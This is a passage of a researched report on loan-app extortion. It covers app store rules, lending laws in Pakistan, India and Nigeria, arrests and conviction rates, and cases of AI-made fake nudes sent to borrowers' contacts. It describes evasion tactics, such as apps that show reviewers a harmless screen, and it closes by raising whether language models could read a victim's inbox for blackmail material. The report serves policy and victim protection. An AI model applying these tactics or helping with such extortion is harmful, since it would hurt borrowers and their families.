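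Apple's defence is reasonable, but it also means that a single review before approval can't be enough. Reviewers would have to check the app again later, opening it through the same advertisements that customers see. The SarangTrap apps in South Korea, distributed outside app stores, used a similar trick, showing a harmless screen until the victim entered an invitation code. A loan app could easily show reviewers a budgeting tool and show its lending pages only to people who clicked on a loan advertisement.

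### Borrowed names and new names

Google requires proof that a lender is allowed to lend, and it must be able to link the licence to the developer's account. It sets extra conditions in seven countries, and several of these conditions use government registers of lenders. Kenyan lenders must appear in the central bank's directory. According to Google's *Policy Deadlines*, store pages in Thailand have had to show the lender's name, maximum rates and all fees since March 2026.

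The seven countries are India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand. There are no such conditions for Mexico and Colombia, where borrowers and former agents have described the same harassment. Lenders there must still obey local law and may have to show documents, but RapiPlata's 100,000 downloads in Colombia suggest that these general requirements are weaker than the conditions in the seven countries.

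Licence checks also give operators a reason to use a licensed company's identity. The fake "Kreditbe" app copied a real lender's name, which could fool a borrower but in principle shouldn't fool a store that matches licences with developer accounts. A licensed company that lends its name to an unlicensed app is harder to catch. India's rules allow platforms that only connect borrowers with registered lenders, provided the store page names those lenders, so a reviewer may find the paperwork in order even if the platform itself makes the threats.

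Operators can also buy an established developer account with a clean record instead of opening a new one. In April, Google announced a policy that requires developers to transfer accounts only through its official process. That process should at least record who took over an account, but people selling accounts to criminals are unlikely to use it.

Renaming an app is even easier. One analyst told Newslaundry that operators whose app disappears upload it again under another name. Google's strictest rule against this applies only in Pakistan, where each licensed lender may publish one app and risks losing its developer accounts if it tries to publish more. Under that rule, the three companies whose 16 apps the Pune call centre handled could have published only one each. Extending it to other countries looks like a simple improvement that would place little burden on honest lenders.

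### Leaving the store

The remaining routes avoid store review. Sideloaded apps, such as those used in the Korean video-chat blackmail, don't have to follow store rules, so they can request contacts, texts and call logs together.

Google has begun to require developers to prove who they are even for apps outside its own store. According to Google's published timeline, since 30 September 2026 apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to come from a verified developer to be installed on certified Android phones. The timeline doesn't make clear whether this first stage covers an app file that a blackmailer sends by chat. The first stage doesn't include India or South Korea. Verification establishes only who published an app, and the groups that persuaded employees to sign as company directors could presumably persuade someone to register as a developer.

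Advertising brings victims to all these routes. The man in Nanded who made 255 payments found his loan app through Facebook and Instagram. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 that matched the nudify network's pattern. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) describes an earlier case in which GatherOne, a Chinese advertising partner of Meta's, cut off the company behind one such app. If Meta checked advertisers as Google checks lenders' licences, it could stop some schemes that never enter a store.

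Finally, an operator can avoid app stores by using a website. A lender that does this loses the phone data its blackmail depends on, but a nudify service loses almost nothing because the customer supplies the photo. Claims Journal describes a survey of 557 American teenagers by Chad Steel of George Mason University, who says many teenagers already reach nudify tools through websites and messaging apps.

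App store enforcement is much more useful against data harvesting than against fake nudes. If a store removes a nudify app, a blackmailer can find another in a few minutes. Keeping a loan app out of the store, or refusing it permission to read contacts, can leave the blackmailer without the victim's contact list to use in threats.

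## What do lending laws and police action add?

Several countries where loan apps spread now forbid licensed lenders from reading a borrower's contacts, even with the borrower's consent. Unlicensed operators ignore these laws, so stopping them depends on agencies that block apps, banks that freeze accounts, and the police. Police in India and Pakistan arrest suspects, but courts there convict very few people of any cybercrime.

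### What a licensed lender may read

Pakistan has the plainest ban. The Securities and Exchange Commission of Pakistan (SECP), which regulates companies and non-bank lenders, issued standards in December 2022 that bar lenders from opening a borrower's contact list or photo gallery "even if the borrower has given consent" (SECP 2022). The only other people a lender may contact are guarantors whom the borrower has named and who have themselves agreed. The borrower can't give that agreement for them by tapping a permission box, so the rule protects third-party contacts in a way that rules based on the borrower's consent don't.

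By July of the following year, according to SECP (2023), each lender could run only one app, and its agents had to call from registered numbers on recorded lines. A borrower could cancel within 24 hours by returning the principal. Shahzad reports that SECP later limited how much a person may borrow, both per loan and in total. The overall limit is meant to stop people from borrowing from one app to repay another. It works only if lenders report their loans to credit bureaus, which SECP (2025) has made compulsory for all non-bank lenders. Illegal apps presumably report nothing, so someone who owes money to 50 of them could still appear free of debt in credit records.

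India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), requires loan apps to get consent to collect data and bans some access even with consent. The current text for non-bank lenders is the *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions* (2025), updated in April 2026. Apps may collect only the data they need, with the borrower's explicit, recorded consent. They must "in any case" stay out of files, media, contact lists and call logs. They may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up the customer. The ban covers call logs, which Google's list for loan apps omits. The Indian rule doesn't name text messages, but its list of banned data ends with "etc." and may cover them.

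The camera exception still lets the lender collect a selfie, and the operators of Moneyfine needed only a selfie to make fake nudes of Indian users.

The same directions require the lender to pay the loan into the borrower's own bank account and, apart from some cash collections, to take repayments directly into its own, with no third party's account in between. A caller who asks a borrower to send money to a stranger's account is therefore almost certainly not working for a lawful lender. The lender must also text or email the borrower the recovery agent's details before the agent makes contact. It remains liable for everything its contractors do, including any threats a recovery firm makes.

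Nigeria replaced its 2022 interim guidelines with binding regulations on 21 July 2025, according to Afriwise's *Key Highlights of the Digital Electronic Online or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations*. Lenders must register with the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC). Lendsqr's *Download the FCCPC Digital Lending Regulations 2025* describes "limits" on access to contacts and call logs, which may be weaker than the bans in Pakistan and India. The rules also cover lenders who advance airtime or mobile data instead of cash.

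The Philippines also bars loan apps from accessing contacts, and Kenya restricts the use of contacts in debt collection. Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, limits licensed online lenders' apps to the camera, microphone and location, so they may not access a borrower's contacts even with consent. Akanji and colleagues treated Indonesia as allowing any access with consent, so their finding that no Indonesian app broke national rules probably understates violations.

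### Who checks the lists of approved lenders?

Enforcing a ban on reading contacts requires inspecting the apps. In Pakistan, lenders must get a security firm approved by the telecoms regulator to certify that their app has no access to customers' personal data. In April 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission of Pakistan (SECP, 2023) published a whitelist of apps for Google to consult before it lists a loan app in the country.

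Akanji and colleagues audited 11 approved Pakistani loan apps in July 2025 and found that nine declared permissions the country bans. The lenders may have changed their apps after certification, but the approved list has only 25 apps (PhoneWorld, *25 SECP-Approved Loan Apps Operating in Pakistan*), few enough to check by hand.

India's list, by contrast, is meant to help customers check whether an app really works with the registered lender it names. Registered lenders upload the names of their own apps, and a compliance officer at each lender certifies that the apps obey the rules. The Reserve Bank of India publishes the list "as is", without validating it (RBI, 2025). The list should expose an impostor such as "Kreditbe", which no registered lender would report as its own. It is much weaker evidence that an app does not access users' contacts, yet Google now requires new loan apps in India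 to be on it. The central bank examines lenders' compliance only on a sample basis, according to Lokmat Times' *Government, RBI strengthen measures against fraudulent loan apps*.

Checking every app would take far more work in Nigeria, where 521 digital lenders had registered by early January 2026, according to Tech Digest. Nearly half of the approved Nigerian apps in the five-country audit broke national rules, but the researchers collected them in the month the new regulations took effect. The result is best used as a baseline for a repeat audit in 2027, which would show whether registration had changed anything.

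### Fines, blocked apps and frozen accounts

Nigeria's regulator can fine a lender up to 100 million naira (very roughly $70,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, Lendsqr reports. For a large lender, 1% of turnover is less than four days' revenue. Losing the regulator's approval should hurt more, especially if app stores and payment companies then drop the lender.

Lenders had until 5 January 2026 to meet the FCCPC's new requirements, and later that month the regulator announced phased enforcement in *Digital Lending Rule* (2026). It revoked the conditional approvals of lenders that had not complied and kept more than 100 unregistered apps on a watchlist, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC begins enforcement on unregistered loan apps, revokes conditional approvals* (2026). Radio Nigeria's *FCCPC Begins Enforcement Against Non-Compliant Digital Lenders* adds that it had begun talks with app hosts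 and payment providers. The privacy regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, was investigating over 400 cases of loan apps breaching privacy, but the number of investigations is weak evidence of whether borrowers get fewer threats.

The effects of a crackdown are clearer in Pakistan. Working with Google, federal investigators and the telecoms regulator, SECP had 120 illegal apps removed from the Google and Apple stores by October 2023. SECP (2023) then found seven illegal apps on websites and blamed the removals for the shift. Later, after action against 141 apps, SECP warned that operators had turned to social media, using sponsored Facebook advertisements for interest-free loans, according to The Standard's *SECP Warns against Exploitative Personal Loan Schemes*.

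The move to apps installed from links probably still lost the operators some borrowers, because installing one means leaving the official store and ignoring warnings. But store rules don't apply to these apps, so the borrowers who do install them are in more danger than before.

In India, the electronics ministry orders illegal loan apps blocked under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre (I4C) monitors the apps, but the states investigate and prosecute, according to TaxGuru's *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026). The ministry therefore can't prosecute the owner of an app it blocks, and state police may face a case with victims in their own city, callers in another state and an owner in Hong Kong.

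Targeting payments partly avoids this problem, because an owner abroad still has to collect money from Indian bank accounts. Since September 2024, I4C has shared a registry of suspects with banks. By June 2026 the registry listed about 3.2 million "layer 1" mule accounts, presumably those that receive money directly from victims, and participating institutions had declined transactions worth ₹25,698 crore, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud*. Authorities had also blocked over 1.5 million SIM cards and the hardware numbers of 577,000 phones.

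These figures cover every kind of fraud, and a declined transaction doesn't always prevent a loss, because the victim may try again with another account. The approach is still appealing against loan apps, because an operator can rename an app in an afternoon but needs people willing to lend their names for each new batch of accounts. Mule accounts were cheap for the group in the Enforcement Directorate's 2025 case, but the price should rise if banks close them faster.

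Evidence that any of this reduced abuse is hard to find. India's central bank first barred licensed lenders' apps from accessing contact lists in September 2022. The campaign group SaveThem India received nearly a fifth fewer complaints a month in 2023 than in 2021, but some of that drop may be due to Google's ban on loan apps reading contacts, which began in May 2023. The group's totals also depend on how much publicity it gets.

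### Arrests and convictions

In early October 2026, Pakistan's National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) raided a call centre in Lahore that allegedly ran several loan apps. It arrested 38 men and one woman and seized 40 laptops and 41 phones. Investigators told Shahzad that the apps asked for access to borrowers' photo galleries and contacts when installed. When someone missed a deadline, staff allegedly used AI tools to make obscene images from the borrower's photos. If that account is right, the operators were still seeking access to phone data that Pakistan had banned in 2022.

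Two days after Shahzad's report, the agency announced that it had arrested 281 people at seven Lahore call centres over fraud, harassment and honey-trapping. Those arrested included 12 Chinese, five Filipino and four other foreign nationals (Hussnain, 2026, *NCCIA Lahore Zone busts seven illegal call centres, arrests 281 suspects*). It is unclear how many of these centres, if any, worked for loan apps.

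Pakistan's record suggests that few of these people will go to prison. A document presented to parliament shows that the NCCIA received 523,749 complaints from 2023 into 2026, registered 5,755 cases and arrested 7,600 people. Courts convicted 199 and acquitted 877, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s Cybercrime Conviction Rate Stayed Below 0.04% Despite 523,000 Complaints* (2026).

The rate in that headline divides convictions by complaints, which is harsh because many complaints never contain enough to start a case. A fairer measure is the share of court outcomes that were convictions, which was about 18% and hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, annual arrests rose from 2,007 to 2,916, but convictions and acquittals together fell from 508 to 207. More raids alone are therefore unlikely to help.

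Even the number of convictions is in dispute. Pakistan's state news agency, APP, reported the NCCIA's own annual total in *Accused sentenced in 774 cybercrime cases during 2025* (2025). Parliament received narrower counts. A minister gave figures for financial crime, reported in The News' *NA concerned over surge in cybercrime*, and the NCCIA's chairman briefed a committee on digital violence against women, according to the National Assembly of Pakistan.

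| Reported by | What the 2025 count covers | Arrests | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPakistani | All cybercrime | 2,916 | 39 |
| APP | All cybercrime | 2,902 | 774 |
| The News | Financial cybercrime | 1,095 | 0 |
| National Assembly of Pakistan | Apparently online abuse of women | – | 26 |

The first two counts nearly agree on arrests but differ twentyfold on convictions. The higher conviction figure would exceed the total number of verdicts, including acquittals, in the parliamentary document for that year, so it may count something else, such as sentences that followed guilty pleas. Loan-app blackmail could fall under either of the narrower counts, both of which are discouraging.

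The chairman told the committee that officers handled an average of about 565 complaints each and that the agency was short of prosecutors and investigators, especially female investigators. Committee members complained that the agency had ignored even their own reports. A factory worker reporting a morphed photo is unlikely to get a better response.

The available Indian figures look similar. *Zero conviction for cyber criminals in AP* (Papasani, 2026) reports that Andhra Pradesh recorded 1,899 cases of cyber cheating in 2020 and 2,528 in 2024, with no convictions in those five years. Police filed charges in fewer than 10% of cases, and the state's director of prosecutions blamed poor investigation skills and weak evidence collection. Cyberabad's police had filed charges in an even smaller share of their loan-app cases, under 3%.

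Philippine police announced 766 cybercrime arrests and 81 convictions in September 2026, according to Astro Awani's *Polis Filipina tahan 766 individu disyaki terlibat kes jenayah siber* (2026). Some of those convictions presumably come from earlier arrests, and the figures cover many offences besides abusive lending.

### Three complaints in Cambodia

Police often say they can't act because victims don't come forward. *Daring to Speak Out* (2022), by the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO, describes what happened when three women in Cambodia did. LICADHO had helped the women.

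Each woman had started by borrowing a small amount, in some cases only $50, for daily expenses or medical care from groups that advertised on Facebook. Interest built up, new lenders contacted the women on Telegram, and collectors pressured their friends and relatives. Then a group called Loanly offered each woman enough to clear her other debts. To get the loan, she had to send naked photographs or video of herself, along with her location and identity documents, and install an app that read her contacts.

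Loanly thus took the blackmail material as security for the loan, so it didn't need to fake any. It threatened to publish the images, posted photographs of the women's families on Facebook with accusations of cheating, and added the women to Telegram groups where other women's naked pictures were already circulating. In one case it began sharing the borrower's own pictures. One woman, whom LICADHO calls Sokhoeun, borrowed $1,000, received less than $600 after fees and paid back almost $1,400, but the harassment continued. Payments stopped the harassment for only a few days, and Loanly wouldn't tell the women how much they owed in total.

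All three filed official complaints with extensive evidence. By August 2022 the interior ministry's cybercrime department had held nobody to account.

Chea Pov, who directed the department, told the South China Morning Post that victims were often too embarrassed to go to the police, and that telling a charity didn't help because police needed evidence. Embarrassment can't explain these three cases, though it may well explain most victims' silence. Identifying the lender was also a problem. The head of Cambodia's tax department said he had no record of the companies, although they needed a central bank licence to lend.

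Victims had reason to expect poor treatment from the authorities. According to The Phnom Penh Post, Cambodian police in a later case contacted a woman only after a newspaper had published her story. They said they had told officers who used "inappropriate language" with a complainant how to behave. Other people told the paper that officials had demeaned them too.

In 2026, Cambodian police arrested an online lender and sent him to court for allegedly posting a borrower's nude images on Facebook when she fell behind on her payments (*Illegal online lender in Cambodia arrested for leaking borrower’s nude photos*, The Star, 2026). His Facebook profile placed him in Battambang province. An individual who threatens people from a traceable account inside the country is much easier to catch than an unregistered company, but he probably harms far fewer people.

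### Laws against fake nudes

Lawmakers have also targeted the images themselves. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone online without consent, including computer-made ones, or to threaten to publish them for purposes such as extortion. Since May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so it would cover a convincing AI image but might not cover one in which a recovery agent has crudely pasted a face onto a naked body.

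India's rules for online platforms have explicitly covered "artificially morphed images" since 2021. Platforms initially had 24 hours to act on a complaint from the person shown. Amendments in force since February 2026 cut the deadline to two hours and require labels on AI-made media, though blackmailers won't label their fakes.

Removal duties help most when an operator posts the picture publicly, as Loanly and the arrested Cambodian lender did with photographs on Facebook. They can also help shut down a Telegram group that circulates many women's pictures and shows new victims that the threat is real.

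Takedown rules do much less when the operator sends an image straight to the borrower's contacts. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it learns about an image only if a recipient reports it. By then the borrower's father or manager has seen the image and has a copy on his phone, so a two-hour deadline comes too late. Most of the money changes hands earlier, while the operator has shown the image only to the borrower and there is nothing to take down. The man in Nanded paid 255 times without any reported exposure.

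Making the threat itself a crime therefore matters more to these victims than speeding up removal. But extortion was already illegal in Cambodia when the three women complained, and a new offence does little where police don't investigate extortion.

### The cost to borrowers

Strict rules could leave poor people with fewer places to borrow. Techpoint Africa points out that many Nigerians can't get credit, and that conventional lenders hesitate to lend partly because the state offers no system for recovering loans. Digital lenders took that risk and gave unsecured loans to millions of people. The law firm Templars warns that Nigeria's regulations may put more pressure on new financial companies. In India, many of the borrowers Ramesh and colleagues interviewed were grateful for the loans.

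A ban on phone data has drawbacks. India's rules now forbid loan apps from reading call logs, so lenders can't approve people with no credit record based on the call patterns that helped predict defaults in Agarwal and colleagues' study. A lender that can't contact anyone also loses the deterrent that worked for the Vietnamese bank. Lenders may respond by refusing more people or charging more.

Pakistan's exception for guarantors avoids some of that loss. Lenders there can still contact a few people who have agreed to it, much as the Vietnamese bank did, without taking the whole address book. India also requires lenders to report to credit bureaus, which should help more over time. Reporting gives people who repay small loans a record they can show the next lender, and it gives lenders a lawful penalty for default.

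Pakistan is also trying to make lawful lending easier. In November 2025 SECP relaxed its experience requirements for founders and chief executives of non-bank lenders, to attract younger entrepreneurs. That may widen the choice of legal apps, but people with little lending experience will then handle more borrowers' data.

The argument about access is weakest for the seven-day loans behind the worst abuse, since many borrowers are probably better off without them. It is stronger for loans repaid over several months, from lenders who charge less and make no threats. If the rules push those lenders out of the market, some of their customers will turn to the apps that ignore the rules.

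## What do image generators add to the threat?

Rules that limit access to contacts and photo galleries still leave a lender with the selfie borrowers take at sign-up. Image generators make it easier to turn that selfie into a fake nude. It is harder to show that they make the threat stronger, because operators were already collecting money with much cruder pictures, and in some places with real ones.

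### Real photographs, pasted faces and generated images

Some lenders don't need to fake nude images because they demand real ones. The Cambodian group Loanly made borrowers send naked photographs or video before it would pay out a loan. Chinese newspapers reported a similar practice in 2016, called "naked loans", in which lenders asked young women, many of them students, for nude photographs showing their identity cards. A borrower can't truthfully claim that such a picture is fake. But she has to agree to supply it, so the method works only on people desperate enough to accept the terms, and everyone else can recognise the danger from the request.

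A blackmailer can paste a person's face onto another body without that person's consent. The Dial's *The Dark World of Deepfaked Debt* (2023) describes Hariharan, a marketing worker in Chennai who applied for ₹15,000 through an app from Google's store and received ₹9,000. The app had promised him 60 days to repay, but on the sixth day someone demanded the full ₹15,000. When he asked for two more days, the recovery agent sent him a faked picture of himself in a sexual position with a woman he didn't know.

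Hariharan zoomed in and saw that someone had taken his face from the app's sign-up photo and pasted it onto another man's body. The picture then went to his wife, colleagues and close friends with a defamatory text underneath. He complained to the police two days later and the calls stopped, but his closest friend still won't talk to him.

Lenders also targeted relatives. K.V.M. Prasad, an assistant police commissioner in Hyderabad, told The Dial that some lenders put a male borrower into a picture with another woman, while others took his wife's photo from his phone's gallery and put her into a picture with another man. One such picture, of a borrower's wife, preceded the couple's suicides in rural Telangana in September 2022.

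Image generators automate the editing. They can also make video, which a recovery agent could hardly have faked by hand between phone calls. Blackmailers still use older methods, though. Loanly was demanding real photographs while Indian agents were pasting faces, and the video-chat blackmailers in South Korea rely on recordings their victims make themselves.

### Cases where police or victims report AI

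The Lahore raid of October 2026, in which Pakistan's cybercrime agency (NCCIA) arrested 39 people, is the clearest case combining loan apps, harvested phone data and AI. In Express News' *لاہور، جعلی لون ایپس اور فحش تصاویر سے شہریوں کو بلیک میل* (2026), the agency's spokesman said the suspects worked from a private housing development under the name Talk Master Private Limited and used at least six apps, including one called Credit Support. They allegedly got into borrowers' photo galleries and contacts, made fake obscene pictures with AI and used the pictures for blackmail.

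According to Shahzad, the investigators had search warrants and sealed the laptops and phones they seized for forensic experts to examine. Pakistan Press Foundation's *NCCIA arrests 39 in Lahore over alleged AI-generated blackmail* (2026) reports that the agency had registered a case by 13 October and was still investigating. Newspapers appear to have reported no court hearing since.

A month later the same agency described a more organised operation in Islamabad. Shoaib Khan, one of its additional directors, told a press conference that officers had arrested 143 people in raids on two call centres within three days. According to his account, reported in Daily The Patriot's *Raid on 2 call centers in Islamabad, revelations about creating obscene content* (2026), staff at one of the centres collected people's information, got into their phone galleries and gave them a small loan. The data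 then went to another floor, where colleagues allegedly used AI to make pornographic pictures or videos for blackmail.

Khan said the suspects were defrauding people in South Asian countries, so some victims may live outside Pakistan and would be unlikely to complain to a Pakistani agency. He said 37 suspects were accused of blackmailing women and also talked about gambling apps, so the 143 arrests probably cover more than one kind of fraud.

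The Russian reports concern debtors, but none of them mentions a loan app. *Коллекторы начали шантажировать должников фото, сгенерированными ИИ* (Серегина, 2026), published on 18 October 2026, describes a Moscow woman who had fallen behind on her loans in the summer and was considering bankruptcy. In October, people who called themselves debt collectors began sending her explicit AI-made pictures with her face every day, along with demands for money.

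All of this comes from one post on a Telegram channel. Antipov (2026) notes in *ИИ раздел должницу за просроченный кредит* that the post does not state how much the woman owed, whether the senders worked for a creditor, which tool they used or where they got her photos. Nothing indicates that the pictures reached anyone she knew. She went to the police, who have not announced a result.

A second Russian story followed in November. A woman took a microloan of 20,000 roubles and says she didn't know whom to repay because the money came from a private individual. About six weeks later, her colleagues and grandmother began receiving generated explicit pictures of her, with demands for 100,000 to 200,000 roubles, five to ten times the loan. The senders then made a fake pornographic video of her elder sister and sent it to the borrower's colleagues and friends, according to *Должнице разослали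 фейковое порно с её сестрой* (Ярощук, 2026).

Lenta.ru's *Коллекторы стали использовать ИИ-порно в шантаже россиян* (2026) reports that the borrower believes the senders picked her sister to cause her more pain. After she wrote about it on social media, other people contacted her with similar stories. Both articles trace back to a single outlet, Baza, so they count as one source. The senders clearly knew who her colleagues and relatives were, but neither article explains how.

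In an older Russian case, from June 2025, debt collectors in Orenburg threatened a woman who was behind on microloans totalling 100,000 roubles. They said they would spread an AI-made video in which her daughter seemed to offer sexual services. She complained to the bailiffs' service, which supervises Russian collectors, and a court fined the company 300,000 roubles, according to Antipov. This suggests that real collection firms, and not only impostors, have used such threats. Russia's interior ministry warned about impostors in January 2026, when its spokeswoman described a stranger who kept demanding an online payment from a woman and threatened to distribute generated pornography.

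Blackmailers don't need the loan either. On 4 June 2026, Delhi police arrested a 30-year-old man who, they say, had posed on social media as someone offering jobs. He allegedly collected young women's CVs, persuaded them to join video calls for "verification", and used AI tools to turn screenshots from the calls into obscene images. IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026) reports that the complaint leading to his arrest involved a 19-year-old woman who received a morphed image of herself over WhatsApp and whose family paid ₹30,000 to have it deleted.

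Months later the man demanded more, and she paid another ₹10,000. He kept asking for money and also wanted the contact details of other young women. She refused, he threatened her again, and she went to the police. They had already arrested him in 2022 and 2023 in cases involving extortion, sexual harassment and stalking, so he seems to have behaved this way before he had image generators.

### How much of the "AI" is established?

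| Case | Who says AI was involved | What police seized | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orenburg, June 2025 | Press account of a penalty case | Nothing reported | Fine for the collection company |
| Delhi, June 2026 | Police | A phone, a SIM card and a Wi-Fi router | Arrest, with the investigation continuing |
| Lahore, October 2026 | Investigators | 40 laptops and 41 phones | Registered case, with forensic tests pending |
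| Moscow, October 2026 | One Telegram channel | Nothing reported | Complaint to police |
| Second Russian case, November 2026 | The borrower, through Baza | Nothing reported | None |
| Islamabad, November 2026 | A senior official of the agency | Nothing reported | Arrests |

None of these accounts mentions a completed forensic test. In Lahore, investigators announced the use of AI before the seized devices had been examined. They may have had other grounds, such as pictures open on a screen or an agent's admission. But the equipment itself, 40 laptops and 41 phones among 39 people, would be normal for any call centre and doesn't show that AI was used.

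The Delhi account comes from the police and is based partly on what the suspect said under interrogation. Indian courts generally can't admit a confession to police as evidence, but his phone may still show how he made the pictures. Even the Orenburg fine doesn't establish how the video was made, because a collector who threatens a debtor breaks Russian law whatever software he uses.

A woman who receives a fake nude of herself usually can't tell whether a person or a program made it. In 2026 most people would guess AI. Reporters make the same guess, and they did so before it was likely to be right. In 2023 The Dial used the word "deepfake" for pictures like Hariharan's, in which he could see that the face was pasted on. An increase in stories about "AI blackmail" may therefore partly reflect a new name for what Indian newspapers used to call morphing.

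Серегина's headline also overstates the evidence. It says that debt collectors have begun blackmailing debtors with AI pictures, but the claim rests on one anonymous woman's account, and the senders may not have been collectors.

Still, blackmailers probably do use image generators. The tools are cheap and easy to find, as the tests of Apple's and Google's stores showed, and it would be surprising if people who fake sexual pictures for a living had ignored them. There is more reason to doubt claims that a particular case involved these tools, or about how common the practice has become.

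The guilt of those arrested is also in doubt. In May 2026 a magistrate in Karachi granted bail to 26 people about a week after the NCCIA arrested them in another call-centre raid, according to The News' *26 suspects granted bail in illegal call centre case* (2026). That case concerned the alleged theft of foreigners' financial data, not loan apps. Bail doesn't mean they were innocent, but since 2023 Pakistani courts have acquitted over four times as many cybercrime defendants as they have convicted. The number of arrests in Lahore and Islamabad is therefore a poor guide to what prosecutors will be able to prove.

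### What is new, and what isn't

With an image generator, a blackmailer no longer needs a second picture with a suitable body, or anyone able to join the two convincingly. Any clothed photo will do, though this is less of a change than it sounds, since the older method also needed only a face from the victim. In Hariharan's case, it came from his sign-up photo.

Relatives aren't new targets either. Police in Hyderabad described altered pictures of borrowers' wives in 2023, and some of the pictures of relatives in other Indian cases may also have been made by hand. But each extra person used to take an agent more editing time. With a generator, an operator who has a borrower's full photo gallery could depict his wife, sister and children in one sitting. A parent who ignores a fake of themselves may still pay to keep one of their daughter from circulating. The Orenburg collectors seem to have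 counted on that, as did whoever allegedly threatened the woman in Boduppal with images of her young daughter.

Fake video is a newer threat than fake photos. Recovery agents with ordinary photo editors couldn't realistically have made the sister's video in the second Russian case or the daughter's in Orenburg. A fake video is probably also harder to explain away than a fake photo, because many people still think video can't be faked.

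Image generators reduce the skill and time needed to make the pictures, but the Islamabad account doesn't fit this neatly. If making them took no effort, each agent could do it at their own desk, as the former Mexican agents said they did on their own phones. Instead, Khan described a separate floor for the work. Perhaps the volume was large enough to justify specialists, or the managers wanted the staff who dealt with borrowers to know as little as possible. Khan may also have made the operation sound more organized than it was.

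Because of image generators, refusing an app access to the phone's gallery protects people less than it did. The Delhi suspect allegedly needed only a screenshot from a video call. A borrower's or relative's profile picture would presumably work too.

Blackmailers who use image generators still need a way to reach people the victim knows. In the Moscow case, the woman received pictures of herself every day, but there is no sign that the senders could reach her family. The borrower in the second Russian case had to face her colleagues and her grandmother. The two women received similar pictures, but the senders in the second case knew more about the people around their victim.

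The Delhi suspect had his victim's CV, phone number and a picture of her face, but apparently not her contacts, and he tried to get other women's details from her. He probably wanted new targets rather than people he could expose her to. A loan app with permission to read her contacts would have given him both without his having to ask.

### Does the picture have to be convincing?

Much of the worst damage on record came from fakes that anyone looking closely would spot, or from material with no fake picture at all. In March 2022, friends and relatives of Hillary, a marketing executive in Pune, received a scan of her financial identity card. Someone had typed across it in red that she was available to make pornographic videos, and had added her phone number. The scan included no altered image of her body. Hillary told The Dial that her in-laws cut off contact with her and that her husband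 left her shortly afterwards. She said someone at the cybercrime office told her, "Just ignore it, ma'am."

Her cousin's contacts received an altered photo made to look like a Facebook post, with the logo. The messages about Sai Aravind, who had borrowed only ₹3,000 before his death, were plain text. In July 2023 a man in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, died by suicide after threats from loan-app recovery agents. Shahzad mentions no images in describing the case.

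Cases like these suggest that a fake picture can work as a threat even if it is crude. The victim knows it is fake, but pays for fear that a father or a manager will open the message and believe it without looking closely.

The family in Delhi paid the first ₹30,000 themselves, although they knew about the picture and presumably believed the young woman when she said it was fake. They paid because people outside the family might have believed the picture, or enjoyed passing it on.

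Realism could still matter in some cases. Hariharan could point to a visible flaw, but a borrower faced with a seamless picture has only their word that it is fake. Someone deciding whether to sack an employee or end an engagement may look harder than a friend glancing at a phone, and a good fake would pass that closer look. The evidence can't show how many borrowers refused to pay because the picture was obviously fake, and a better picture would work on those people.

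### Will people stop believing such pictures?

As fakes become common, an obscene picture from an unknown number should prove less. In 2022, someone in Hariharan's position had to explain that an agent had taken his sign-up photo and edited it. In 2026 he could say "it's AI" and most people would know what he meant. If that answer became automatic, the threat would lose much of its force, and victims of real recordings would benefit too, since they could give the same answer. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the equivalent effect in politics, in which a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes exist.

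Some victims already act on this idea. The borrower in the second Russian case told her story on social media after the pictures had reached her colleagues. Announcing that the pictures are fake explains them to everyone, including people who haven't seen them yet, and weakens the sender's threat. She also gave up some privacy, because anyone who read the post learned about the debt.

Even if recipients don't believe the image is real, that may not be enough to protect the victim. The message usually discloses a real unpaid debt, and many borrowers chose an app specifically to keep their borrowing private. The image also does harm when nobody believes it. A grandmother who opens a pornographic image of her granddaughter may know at once that it is fake and still be distressed. Colleagues who know it is fake have still seen it, and the victim has to keep working with them.

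Disbelief also protects borrowers only if it is widespread and they know it is. A borrower who expects friends to dismiss the picture may still worry about an uncle who would believe it. Operators choose recipients like him for this reason, and a harvested contact list makes it easy to look for them. Older relatives and people who have never heard of nudify tools are likely to be the last to learn that such pictures prove nothing.

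The published cases can't show how far growing disbelief has already weakened the threat. Someone who recognises a fake, blocks the sender and forgets about it doesn't usually file a police report or talk to a journalist. Most known cases are ones where the threat worked, so they would look much the same whether it now works on half of borrowers or on one in a hundred. Growing disbelief is only one of several possible reasons for the recent fall in Cyberabad's loan-app cases.

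Tests of whether people can tell AI images from real ones don't measure what matters to a borrower, which is how their contacts treat them afterwards. A recipient may fail to spot a fake and still side with the victim, or spot it and gossip anyway. Researchers seem not to have asked the contacts. In one discouraging example from 2022, a friendship of Hariharan's ended even though the picture was visibly pasted together.

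The usual official advice, which Antipov repeats, is to send no money, because payment doesn't guarantee that the blackmail will stop, and to save the messages, numbers and account details for the police. This is sound, but it is meant only for the victim, who already knows the picture is false. Public warnings could also tell parents, employers and in-laws that a message with such a picture is a common way to extort money from someone they know, since the blackmailer is relying on their reaction.

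## Can language models do the work of the people behind these schemes?

A fake picture loses some of its force once people expect fakes. A true secret is harder to dismiss, and many phones contain one. Recovery agents seldom had time to search for secrets, but a language model can read a whole inbox in minutes and then write to its owner. Experiments show fairly well that models can do the reading. Experiments on whether models can get people to pay have had mixed results, and none of them tested blackmail.

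### Reading the inbox

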